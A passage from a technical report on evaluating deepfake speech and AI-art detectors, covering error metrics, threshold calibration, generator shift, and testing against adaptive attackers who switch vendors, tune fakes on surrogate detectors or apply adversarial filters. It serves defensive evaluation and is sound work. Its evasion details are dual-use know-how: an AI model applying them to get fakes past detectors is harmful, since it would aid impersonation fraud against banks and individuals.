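Published results sometimes fill part of such a table. For AUDETER's Spark-TTS detector, switching to congressional speech raised the equal error rate far more than switching the generator to F5-TTS, but less than switching it to ChatTTS. So whether the generator or the recordings matter more can depend on which new generator the evaluator picks.

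Training and test conditions can also interact. Elabid and Arar found that, with some WavLM layers, trimming silence from the In-the-Wild test files lowered the EER only if they had also trimmed the training files. Testing either change alone would not have revealed this interaction.

An interaction is harder to measure precisely than a single error rate because it combines four EERs, each with its own uncertainty. If each EER has a standard error of 1 point and the four are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval of about 4 points either side of the estimate. Detector C's interaction of 18 points would be well beyond that margin, but an interaction of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

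## Fixing the decision threshold and reporting errors

Each equal error rate (EER) in a two-by-two test has its own threshold, set using labels that a user does not have. When the generator changes, the EER therefore usually makes the detector look more accurate than it would be in use.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a published speech detector, an XLS-R model with AASIST on top, trained on ASVspoof 2019 data. They set the threshold where its two error rates were equal on the 2019 test files, then used the same threshold on two other collections.

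| Test data | EER | False alarms at the old threshold | Missed fakes at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

At the threshold a user would have had, the detector labelled almost four in five genuine recordings as fake, even though its EER of 11.2% suggests it is mediocre but usable. In-the-Wild differs from the 2019 data in its recordings as well as its generators, so the false alarms don't isolate the effect of a new generator.

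The equal error rate (EER) does not show whether a threshold is badly placed, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Zhou and Wang prove that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the EER unchanged. If *g* is a strictly increasing function, a file scores above *t* before the rescaling exactly when it scores above *g*(*t*) afterwards, so the same pairs of error rates can still be achieved. A developer can therefore make a threshold better or worse without changing the EER.

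A stricter version uses one threshold for several test sets. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports two figures for each detector on its leaderboard of 14 test sets. The average EER allows a different threshold for each set, while the pooled EER combines all the scores and uses one threshold. Syntra's commercial detector had an average EER of 5.76% and a pooled EER of 11.29%. Whispeak's two figures were almost the same, at 3.05% and 3.00%. Pooling still needs labels to find the threshold, and it gives large test sets more weight, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough measure of how far the best threshold moves from set to set.

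### The detection cost

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 ranked entries by a detection cost instead of the EER. They wanted a measure that could use a threshold set in advance and treat one kind of error as more serious than the other. In their notation, the cost at threshold τ is

DCF(τ) = β × *P*miss(τ) + *P*fa(τ).

ASVspoof papers swap the names of the two errors, so in the terms used here, with their value for β,

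detection cost = 1.9 × false alarm rate + missed-fake rate.

The 1.9 follows from two assumptions that Wang and colleagues (2024) state: 5% of files are fake, and a missed fake costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the average cost per file is

0.95 × 1 × false alarm rate + 0.05 × 10 × missed-fake rate
= 0.95 × false alarm rate + 0.5 × missed-fake rate.

Dividing by 0.5 gives the formula. The false alarm rate has the larger weight because genuine files outnumber fakes by 19 to 1, even though each missed fake is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

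Accepting every file costs 1, so a detector with a cost above 1 is worse than having no detector. Rejecting every file costs 1.9.

### Minimum cost, actual cost and calibration

The minimum cost uses the threshold that works best on the test files, so it makes a detector look better than it is, as the EER does. The actual cost uses a threshold fixed before anyone sees the test files.

A single threshold can suit every team's detector only if all the scores mean the same thing. The organisers asked for log-likelihood ratios:

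*s* = log(probability of this evidence if the file is genuine ÷ probability of this evidence if it is synthetic).

Positive scores favour "genuine", the reverse of the convention in this report's earlier examples. If the scores are well calibrated, the best threshold follows from the prior odds and how bad each error is assumed to be. The odds that a file is genuine are 19 to 1 before it is scored. Accepting it is the better choice if the odds are still above 10 to 1 afterwards, because accepting a fake is assumed to be ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine file. The likelihood ratio must therefore exceed 10/19, so the threshold is log(10/19), or about −0.64.

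The best open entry, from team T45, had an EER of 2.59% and a minimum cost of 0.075, but its actual cost was 1.0. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the prescribed threshold of −0.64, so the detector accepted every file, including all 542,086 fakes. Thirteen other open entries had an actual cost of 1.0, including two more of the top four.

| Entry | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Log-likelihood-ratio cost |
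|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45, open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.792 |
| T27, open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.193 |
| T17, open | 5.99% | 0.173 | 1.000 | 2.322 |
| T32, closed | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 | 0.946 |
| T24, closed | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.418 |

At the prescribed threshold, T24's submitted scores would have given far better results than T45's, although T24's EER was four times as high. Fixing the threshold in advance barely worsened T24's results.

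T45's detector could tell real speech from fake very well, but its scores were poorly scaled. The rules encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and the ranking used the minimum cost, so teams had little to gain from calibration. Wang and colleagues (2026) later treated each T45 score *y* as a probability and converted it to log(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)). This greatly reduced the cost over a wide range of thresholds without retraining. They suggest that future challenges may rank entries by a measure that is sensitive to calibration.

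The last column of the table is such a measure. The log-likelihood-ratio cost does not depend on any one threshold:

*C*llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e^(−*s*)) over genuine files + average of log₂(1 + e^*s*) over synthetic files].

A score of 0, meaning no evidence either way, adds a penalty of 1 bit. If the score means the evidence favours "genuine" by 9 to 1, the penalty is 0.15 bits when the file is genuine but 3.32 bits when it is synthetic, so confident mistakes weigh most heavily in the total. A detector with a value above 1 would do better on this measure by giving every file a score of 0. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* treats values above 1 as a sign of both poor calibration and weak separation of real from fake. But poor calibration alone can be enough to push the value above 1, since T17 had a value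 of 2.32 despite an EER of 5.99%.

More recent detectors have much lower costs on the same files. Selvarajan and colleagues report a minimum cost of 0.0036 and an actual cost of 0.0064 for Neural Defend's model. Its scores are not calibrated log-likelihood ratios either, but it separates these files so well that the actual cost is only 0.0028 above the minimum. Its training data is undisclosed, so the threshold might not hold for a new generator.

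### Calibrating on familiar generators

Calibration also has a single-vendor problem, because it normally requires labelled fakes. The usual method replaces each score *s* with *a* × *s* + *b*, and chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the loss on a labelled set. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for detecting fake audio, tested this on ASVspoof 5 by fitting the calibration on the development attacks and applying it to the 16 evaluation attacks. The table gives actual costs.

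| Detector | Calibration | Development attacks | Evaluation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech model (SSL-MHFA) | Before | 0.121 | 0.417 |
| | After | 0.047 | 0.224 |
| ResNet18 | Before | 0.741 | 0.887 |
| | After | 0.283 | 0.723 |

Calibration almost halved the first detector's cost on the evaluation attacks, but it was still nearly five times the cost on the development attacks. The development figures are too favourable because the researchers fitted the calibration on those files. The detector also separated real from fake less well on the evaluation data, with an EER of 8.1% compared with 1.2%, which rescaling the scores cannot fix. The results still suggest that if a calibration set contains only one vendor's fakes, a score that means "100 to 1 in favour of synthetic" on that vendor's speech may mean much less on another's.

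Users without labels can try to adjust the threshold from the scores alone, but this is risky. Zhou and Wang tested a method that assumes the quarter of files with the most genuine-looking scores are real and the quarter with the least genuine-looking scores are fake, then fits a boundary between them. On In-the-Wild, it cut false alarms from 78.7% to 47.3%, while missed fakes rose only from 0.3% to 1.5%. On the ASVspoof 2021 files, 96% of which were fake, even the most genuine-looking quarter was mostly fakes, and the adjusted detector accepted every file. No correction they tested on both collections helped on both.

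### What a new generator does to 10,000 files

Suppose a company checks 10,000 recordings, of which 500 are fake, using a detector whose threshold gives a 2% false alarm rate. The detector wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 genuine recordings. It catches 99% of fakes from the generator it was trained on, but the catch rate falls to 70% when attackers switch to a new generator.

| | Familiar generator | New generator |
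|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 495 | 350 |
| Fakes missed | 5 | 150 |
| Genuine files flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Precision | 495 ÷ 685 = 72.3% | 350 ÷ 540 = 64.8% |
| Detection cost | 1.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.048 | 1.9 × 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.338 |

The detector misses 30 times as many fakes and its detection cost rises sevenfold, but its precision falls by less than eight percentage points. Staff who review only the flagged files would see fewer flags and a slightly higher share of false alarms, which they could easily mistake for a drop in the number of fakes submitted. To notice the missed fakes, they would have to check some of the files that the detector accepted, or test it regularly on fakes from new generators.

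If only 50 of the 10,000 recordings were fake, precision would be about 20% even with the familiar generator. The weight in the cost formula would rise from 1.9 to 0.1 × 0.995 ÷ 0.005 = 19.9. The cost would then be 0.408, almost all from false alarms, and the company should probably choose a stricter threshold. Users cannot adapt precision or a single cost to their own mix of files without the two error rates, so an evaluation should always report those as well.

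### A fixed threshold and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, tested detectors under the conditions users face when a new generator is released. They trained five detectors to distinguish human artwork from images made by two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each detector was a pretrained vision network, left unchanged, with one trainable layer on top.

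For each detector, the researchers tried 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 on 15,000 validation images. They chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy and then kept it fixed. All the fake images in the validation set came from the two older generators.

The new test set had 10,000 human works that the detectors had not trained on and 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. To keep the subjects similar, Thakur and colleagues used software to caption each human work, then gave the captions to the generator as prompts. Each half was divided equally among the same ten art styles. In the table, "old" means new images from the two older generators, and "new" means images from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

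| Detector | Balanced accuracy, old | Balanced accuracy, new | Missed fakes, old | Missed fakes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 43.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 2.8% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 71.3% | 3.8% | 53.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 71.6% | 5.2% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 7.1% | 58.1% |

CLIP, the best detector, went from missing 3 fakes in 1,000 to missing 432. False alarm rates barely changed for any of the five detectors, and CLIP's fell from 0.32% to 0.19%. With the ASVspoof weights, CLIP's detection cost rose from 0.009 to 0.436. Stable Diffusion 3.5 belongs to the same product line as one of the training generators, so a detector can fail this badly on a later release of a familiar product.

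The threshold explains a good part of CLIP's failure. CLIP's AUC on the new test set was still 0.966, so it gave most of the new images higher scores than most human works. A lower threshold would probably have caught many of the missed images with a modest rise in false alarms. ResNet-18's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.796, so it lost much more of its ability to tell the two groups apart, and changing the threshold would not restore that ability.

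One way to avoid CLIP's problem is to choose the threshold from genuine files alone, for example by accepting a false alarm rate of 1%. This needs no fakes from the new generator, and it would have allowed a lower threshold for CLIP than the one that maximised balanced accuracy on old fakes. It doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of fakes, and it works only if the genuine files resemble those the user will check.

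The size of the drop may be specific to this experiment. Thakur and colleagues tested only one new generator, and detectors that adapt the whole network might transfer better. They also shrank the images for most of the detectors to 224 by 224 pixels, which can remove fine traces of generation. The results also varied by style. On average, the five detectors caught 76% of the new images in the style of Japanese ukiyo-e prints but only 34% of those in the realist style.

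These errors were mainly missed fakes, whereas in Zhou and Wang's test nearly all the loss in performance came from false alarms. This is probably because Thakur and colleagues kept the same source of genuine media, while Zhou and Wang's test on In-the-Wild replaced studio recordings with speech from the internet. An evaluator has to report both error rates, because a change of data can worsen either one. Training on more generators may make a fixed threshold more reliable even where it barely improves the EER, as Huang, Mao and Qian found for speech.

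### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to judge a detector at the threshold it will use. The example entries are invented and use the counts from the 10,000-file example, with a separate batch of 500 fakes for each generator.

| Item | What to give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Its value, the date and the data used to set it | 0.62, set on 1 March for 2% false alarms on 5,000 genuine calls; no test generator used |
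| False alarms | A rate for each source of genuine media | Phone calls: 60 of 6,000 (1.0%); voice messages: 130 of 3,500 (3.7%) |
| Missed fakes | A rate for each generator and version | Familiar generator: 5 of 500 (1%); new generator: 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Intervals | A range for each rate, and the number of unrelated generators tested | 0.4 to 2.3%; 26 to 34%; two generators |
| Abstentions | Files with no verdict, counted separately for genuine files and each generator | Genuine: 12; familiar generator: 3; new generator: 40; all additional to the counts above |
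| Test date | When the test ran, with the versions of the detector and generators | 10 to 12 June; detector 2.1 |

An overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of genuine media, even after an evaluator resets the threshold. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) describes a test of 16 video detectors on three collections of genuine conversations. The researchers reset each detector's threshold for each collection, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate overall. On one collection, all 16 detectors still raised more false alarms when the person on screen was not speaking, and 15 did on each of the other two. A bank that checks video calls could therefore wrongly flag customers more often while they listen than while they speak.

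A report should also break down missed fakes by generator. On the open-source part of SpeechFake, Neural Defend's model caught 99.92% of fakes, but 635 of its 665 misses were recordings rebuilt by one vocoder, BigVGAN. The model missed 5% of BigVGAN's output.

When a claim is about new generators, its confidence interval should account for variation between generators as well as between files. In *From Scores to Evidence* (2026), which compares ways of calibrating speech detectors, one method's equal error rate (EER) was 1.72 points lower than an alternative's. Resampling the files gave a 95% interval of 0.67 to 2.65 points for this improvement. Resampling the eight groups of held-out attacks instead gave a range from an improvement of 3.66 points to a deterioration of 0.12. The advantage was therefore clear for more files from the same kinds of attack, but uncertain for new generators.

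Abstentions can make a weak detector look strong. If a detector gives no verdict on 100 of 500 fakes and catches 350 of the other 400, its catch rate is 87.5% among the fakes it judged but only 70% among all the fakes. Reports should count technical failures separately. Selvarajan and colleagues planned to record files the service could not process as unscored, rather than as right or wrong, but the service processed every file.

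The date of a test matters because an online detector, like a generator, can change without notice. Neural Defend's results do not include the version of the service, so Selvarajan and colleagues submitted the same 20 recordings every 30 minutes throughout the test. The outputs never changed, which is good evidence that all the results came from one model at one threshold.

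## Testing against attackers who adapt to the detector

A new generator's output usually differs from a detector's training data by accident, because its developers were trying to improve the speech and probably never considered the detector. An adaptive attacker chooses or alters synthetic media to evade the detector, so the files the detector receives are no longer a representative sample of what generators produce.

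A detector can do well on unseen generators and still be easy for an attacker to beat. Suppose it catches 95% of a new generator's files. If an attacker submits 20 versions of a fake, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a bank might block a caller after the third attempt, but a catch rate for single files still doesn't measure how well a detector withstands repeated attempts.

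A detector that passes a test against attackers may still fail on new generators. A developer can train a detector to withstand many alterations of one vendor's speech without testing it on another's. The detector might then catch speech from the familiar generator even after a skilled attacker alters it, but miss unaltered speech from a new one.

### Switching vendors

The simplest adaptation is to switch vendors, which attackers can do without technical skill if they know that a detector was built on one vendor's data. Their success rate is then the detector's missed-fake rate on the new vendor's output. For the Effort detector, trained on Google's figures and tested on OpenAI's, that rate was 71.6%.

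A speech contest shows how much an attacker can gain by choosing the right generator. In *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) tested detectors from 12 teams on files the teams had never seen, including 200 clips from each of 13 generators. The table gives approximate catch rates on five of the generators for the two most accurate teams, from Politecnico di Milano and Purdue University, calculated from the published balanced accuracies.

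| Generator | Clones voices | Caught by Milan | Caught by Purdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Yes | 99% | 96% |
| OpenAI | No | 77% | 90% |
| Edge (Microsoft voices) | No | 41% | 86% |
| HierSpeech | Yes | 57% | 44% |
| Zonos | Yes | 47% | 16% |
| Average of all 13 | | 79% | 74% |

An attacker who picked a generator at random would have got 21% of clips past the Milan detector, while one who knew to pick Edge would have got 59% past. But Edge doesn't clone voices, so someone impersonating a particular person would have done best with Zonos, which would have got 53% past. The best generator for an attacker also depends on the detector, since Purdue's caught most of the Edge clips.

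### Stating the threat model

A claim that a detector resists attack means little unless the evaluator states the threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants to achieve. The examples in the table are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Whether the attacker wants a fake to pass or a genuine file to look fake | A fake must pass |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the detector's design, training data and defences | Knows which vendor supplied training data |
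| Feedback | Whether the attacker sees scores, only verdicts, or nothing | Verdicts only |
| Queries | How many files the attacker can submit | 20 per recording |
| Quality | How much damage to the audio is acceptable, and who judges it | Listeners understand at least 90% of the words |
| Speaker | Whether the voice must pass as a particular person, and to whom | The bank's speaker verification system accepts it |

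Scores are more useful to an attacker than verdicts, because a score can show that a change helped even when the detector still flags the file. A detector that withstands an attacker who sees only verdicts may therefore be much weaker against one who can also see its scores.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter too. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) compares a speech detector hardened against attack with an ordinary baseline. Under a standard attack, the hardened detector had an EER of 3.81% and the baseline 11.42%. Under an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence, the figures were 7.93% and 22.10%. The hardened detector did much better both times, but testing it with only the standard attack would have understated its error under the second attack by more than half. The baseline's error also nearly doubled, although it had no such defence to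 get around, so the second attack may be stronger in general.

Besides EERs like these, a test of attackers should report how many fakes pass at the threshold in use.

*Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026), a system that Resemble AI uses to test its own detector, automatically alters recordings and looks for versions that change the detector's score. In the published run, it produced 17,405 altered versions of four genuine and four synthetic recordings. Before submitting a version to the detector, the system checked that speech recognition software still transcribed the words with an error rate below 15% and that the voice still resembled the original speaker's. It rejected 72% of the versions, leaving 4,847. That is about 600 queries per recording, far more than a bank would probably allow one caller.

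The 100 largest score changes all came from genuine recordings. At least for this detector, making real speech look fake was easier than making fake speech look real. That would help someone discredit an authentic recording, so an evaluation should test for induced false alarms as well as missed fakes. But four genuine recordings are a very small sample, and Müller and colleagues do not report what share of the altered versions changed the verdict.

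### Surrogate detectors in ASVspoof 5

An attacker who cannot query the real detector may be able to practise on a surrogate detector, a stand-in built from public code and data. The attacker hopes that files that fool the surrogate will also fool the real detector.

ASVspoof 5 had three surrogate detectors. One used the AASIST design, another used RawNet2, and the third was a smaller network that used hand-designed features. Contributors could submit up to 500 synthetic files in each round. They received feedback on how well the files fooled the detectors and a surrogate speaker verification system, and an estimate of the files' audio quality.

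According to Wang and colleagues (2025), contributors made only modest use of this service, probably because improving a generator this way takes a lot of work. Their paper follows three attacks through several rounds. Only the contributor of A11, a variant of the speech generator Tacotron 2, chose a final version by how well it fooled the detectors. The other two contributors were trying to fool speaker verification.

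A11 was still one of the easier attacks to detect. The organisers' RawNet2 baseline had an EER of 15.2% on it, the lowest for any of the eight development attacks, and AASIST had 4.8%, the second lowest. A11 also didn't fool speaker verification much more often than an ordinary person with a different voice would. The untuned version might have done even worse, but there are no baseline results for it. So tuning an attack against a surrogate doesn't necessarily make it a hard test.

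### What the adversarial filters did

The organisers used two kinds of adversarial filter, which alter finished synthetic speech to mislead a particular model. Malafide targets an AASIST detector, while Malacopula targets a speaker verification system.

Each cell in the table shows the equal error rate (EER) that Wang and colleagues (2025) report for an attack before and after filtering. For the two detectors, a higher EER means the fakes are harder to detect, while for speaker verification it means they pass more easily as the target speaker.

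| Filter's target | Underlying generator | RawNet2 | AASIST | Speaker verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | ZMM-TTS (A17 to A18) | 22.6% → 57.6% | 16.4% → 50.0% | 44.6% → 34.3% |
| Detector | ToucanTTS (A09 to A23) | 16.8% → 30.4% | 7.1% → 32.8% | 17.0% → 27.1% |
| Detector | Joined recorded speech (A12 to A20) | 78.9% → 47.0% | 78.9% → 33.7% | 37.1% → 35.8% |
| Speaker verification | In-house voice converter (A26 to A27) | 42.0% → 38.9% | 31.4% → 27.6% | 15.8% → 34.7% |
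| Speaker verification | ToucanTTS variant (A22 to A31) | 24.5% → 33.2% | 17.6% → 27.5% | 27.5% → 37.1% |
| Speaker verification | DiffVC (A25 to A32) | 29.8% → 29.8% | 21.0% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 29.3% |
| Both | ZMM-TTS (A17 to A30) | 22.6% → 42.3% | 16.4% → 42.9% | 44.6% → 41.1% |

The clearest evidence against the detectors comes from ZMM-TTS, because its filtered and unfiltered files are both in the evaluation set. The Malafide filter raised AASIST's EER from 16.4% to 50.0%, which is chance level. The increase was even larger on files without codecs, from 8.3% to 52.2%, so codecs did not cause it. RawNet2's EER rose by about as much, although the filter did not target it. But AASIST uses part of RawNet2's design, and both baselines were trained on the same data, so this is only evidence that the attack transfers between closely related detectors.

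The comparisons for A09 and A12 are less closely matched because those unfiltered attacks are in the development set, which has different speakers and no codecs. When only the filtered files without codecs are counted, AASIST's EER for ToucanTTS still rises from 7.1% to 30.0%, but the speaker verification EER falls from 17.0% to 13.3%, so the apparent gain against speaker verification disappears.

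On the joined recorded speech, the filter made the fakes easier to detect. Without it, both baselines had rated them as more genuine than real speech. The filter for speaker verification worked as intended, raising that system's EER by about 10 to 19 points on the three attacks that used it alone, but its effect on the detectors was mixed.

The challenge entries showed a broadly similar pattern. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, for the better half of the entries in the closed condition, Malafide caused "a substantial increase" in detection cost on ZMM-TTS. Malacopula, alone or combined with Malafide, raised the cost by less. In a separate track that combined detection with speaker verification, Malacopula raised the typical cost by more than 0.1. The gap between filtered and ordinary attacks was much smaller in the open condition, though filtered attacks were still generally harder.

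The filters also damaged the audio. The organisers used software to predict how listeners would rate the quality of each file, then calculated how well those ratings alone separated fakes from genuine speech. Before the Malafide filter, the predicted quality of ZMM-TTS was close to that of real recordings, with an EER of 43.1%. The filter lowered the EER to 9.2%. All seven filtered attacks had lower predicted quality than their unfiltered versions.

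The organisers also noticed poor quality when they listened informally, though no listening panel confirmed the predictions. Malafide also made the ZMM-TTS fakes less likely to pass speaker verification. Some files that fooled a detector might therefore not have fooled a person or passed a bank's speaker verification.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is not an adaptive test

The contributors never had access to the detectors that teams submitted, so the evaluation files only test whether attacks prepared on other detectors also work on the submitted ones. They don't test whether an attacker could adapt to a submitted detector.

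The teams, by contrast, got feedback on the attacks. During the first phase of the challenge, they could submit scores up to four times a day and see results on part of the evaluation set (Wang et al., 2024). In the final phase they could submit only once, which limited how closely they could fit their detectors to the test.

A fixed test set includes alterations that make fakes easier to catch, which an adaptive attacker can discard while keeping the ones that work. The best closed entry had a lower detection cost on A27 and A30 than on the same attacks without filters, so an attacker who could query that detector would have submitted the unfiltered versions. Against the baselines, the same attacker would have left the joined recorded speech unfiltered.

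It also lacks alterations designed to fool the newest detectors. The filters had less effect on entries that used pretrained speech models, which could mean that these detectors are harder to fool or only that the filters were better suited to a different detector design. To tell which, a team would have to design attacks specifically for the detectors that use pretrained models.

A fixed test set is still useful because every detector runs on the same files and other researchers can repeat the test. An evaluator should treat it as one stage of a longer test.

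### A staged test

The organisers of the SAFE challenge tested detectors on raw synthetic speech, then on speech after common processing such as compression, and finally on speech altered to hide its origin. Across the three stages, the Milan team's catch rate fell from 79% to 67% to 39%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 5% to 8%. Because the organisers left the genuine recordings unaltered, the test does not measure how many false alarms similar changes to real speech would cause. The test was also fixed, since nobody chose the alterations in response to a particular team's detector.

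A fuller sequence would add attackers who can choose and respond:

1. **Ordinary output.** Freeze the detector and its threshold, then test it on genuine speech and unaltered fakes from familiar and held-out generators.
2. **Choice among generators.** Let the attacker pick from several vendors' products that can do the job, including voice cloning if the fake must pass as someone. The attacker should choose using one batch of files, and the evaluator should measure success on another, so that a lucky batch does not inflate the result.
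3. **Attacks prepared on a surrogate.** Have the attacker prepare altered files with a stand-in detector and submit them all at once. Testing the unaltered version of each file as well shows whether the alteration helped.
4. **Limited queries.** Give a separate team the same access as a real attacker, with a fixed number of submissions and only the feedback that the deployed service returns.
5. **Update and fresh retest.** Let the developer use the results to improve the detector, freeze the new version, then repeat the earlier stages with new recordings and new attacks.

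The team in stage 4 should not include the detector's developers, who have an interest in a good result and may overlook weaknesses they did not think to defend against. The developers' own tests are still worth running beforehand. Resemble AI, for example, adds the alterations that *Proteus* finds to the detector's training data, then runs the search again to check the fix and look for new weaknesses. Müller and colleagues do not report error rates before and after this retraining, so it isn't clear how much it helps.

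A retest needs new attacks because a detector can learn to recognise the old ones. Suppose a team alters 100 fake recordings and gets 30 past a detector. After an update, only 4 of those 30 files still pass, 87% fewer. The team then alters 100 new fake recordings to attack the updated detector, and 24 pass. That is only 20% fewer than the original 30, and with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. The retest should also include ordinary genuine files, since training on altered speech might raise false alarms.

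Feedback from a test can also make it less informative for later versions of a detector. In SAFE, teams saw their accuracy on only about half the generators while they were still submitting. The Milan detector caught about 86% of clips from those generators but about 70% from the rest. The hidden generators may have been harder to detect, but keeping some generators hidden is a sensible precaution for the retest.

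### Reporting the attacker's success

Reports should give the attacker's success rate both per attempt and within a stated number of attempts. In this invented example, a team makes 20 attempts to get each of 100 fake recordings past the detector. The table shows how many recordings had at least one version pass within the number of attempts allowed.

| Attempts allowed per recording | Passed the detector | Passed and remained usable |
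|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 5 | 21 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| 20 | 52 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Suppose 60 of the 2,000 attempts produced a usable file that passed, a success rate of 3% per attempt, and an attacker with 20 attempts per recording succeeded on 30% of recordings. Neither rate can be calculated from the other. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance, 20 attempts would succeed 46% of the time. The 30% rate is lower because the successes are concentrated in recordings that are easy to get past the detector.

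The last column matters because a file that passes the detector is useless to the attacker if nobody can understand it or the voice no longer sounds like the target. The check should match the setting. Listeners should judge the words and the voice of a fake posted on social media, while a fake used in a call to a bank should also have to pass the bank's speaker verification system. An evaluator who discards unusable versions before submitting them, as *Proteus* does, should report how many, because the attacker spends time making them even though they use up no queries.

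If the team had failed on all 100 recordings, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate would be about 3%. That bound would apply only to similar recordings, the same budget and that team's methods, so it would provide little evidence about what a more skilled team could do.

The report can include the threat model and the success rates without explaining how to evade the detector. Müller and colleagues withhold the exact settings of the alterations that worked. The ASVspoof organisers have released their attack files but share the surrogate detectors and attack-generation protocols only on request. This lets other researchers test new detectors on the same files while making it harder for attackers to produce more.
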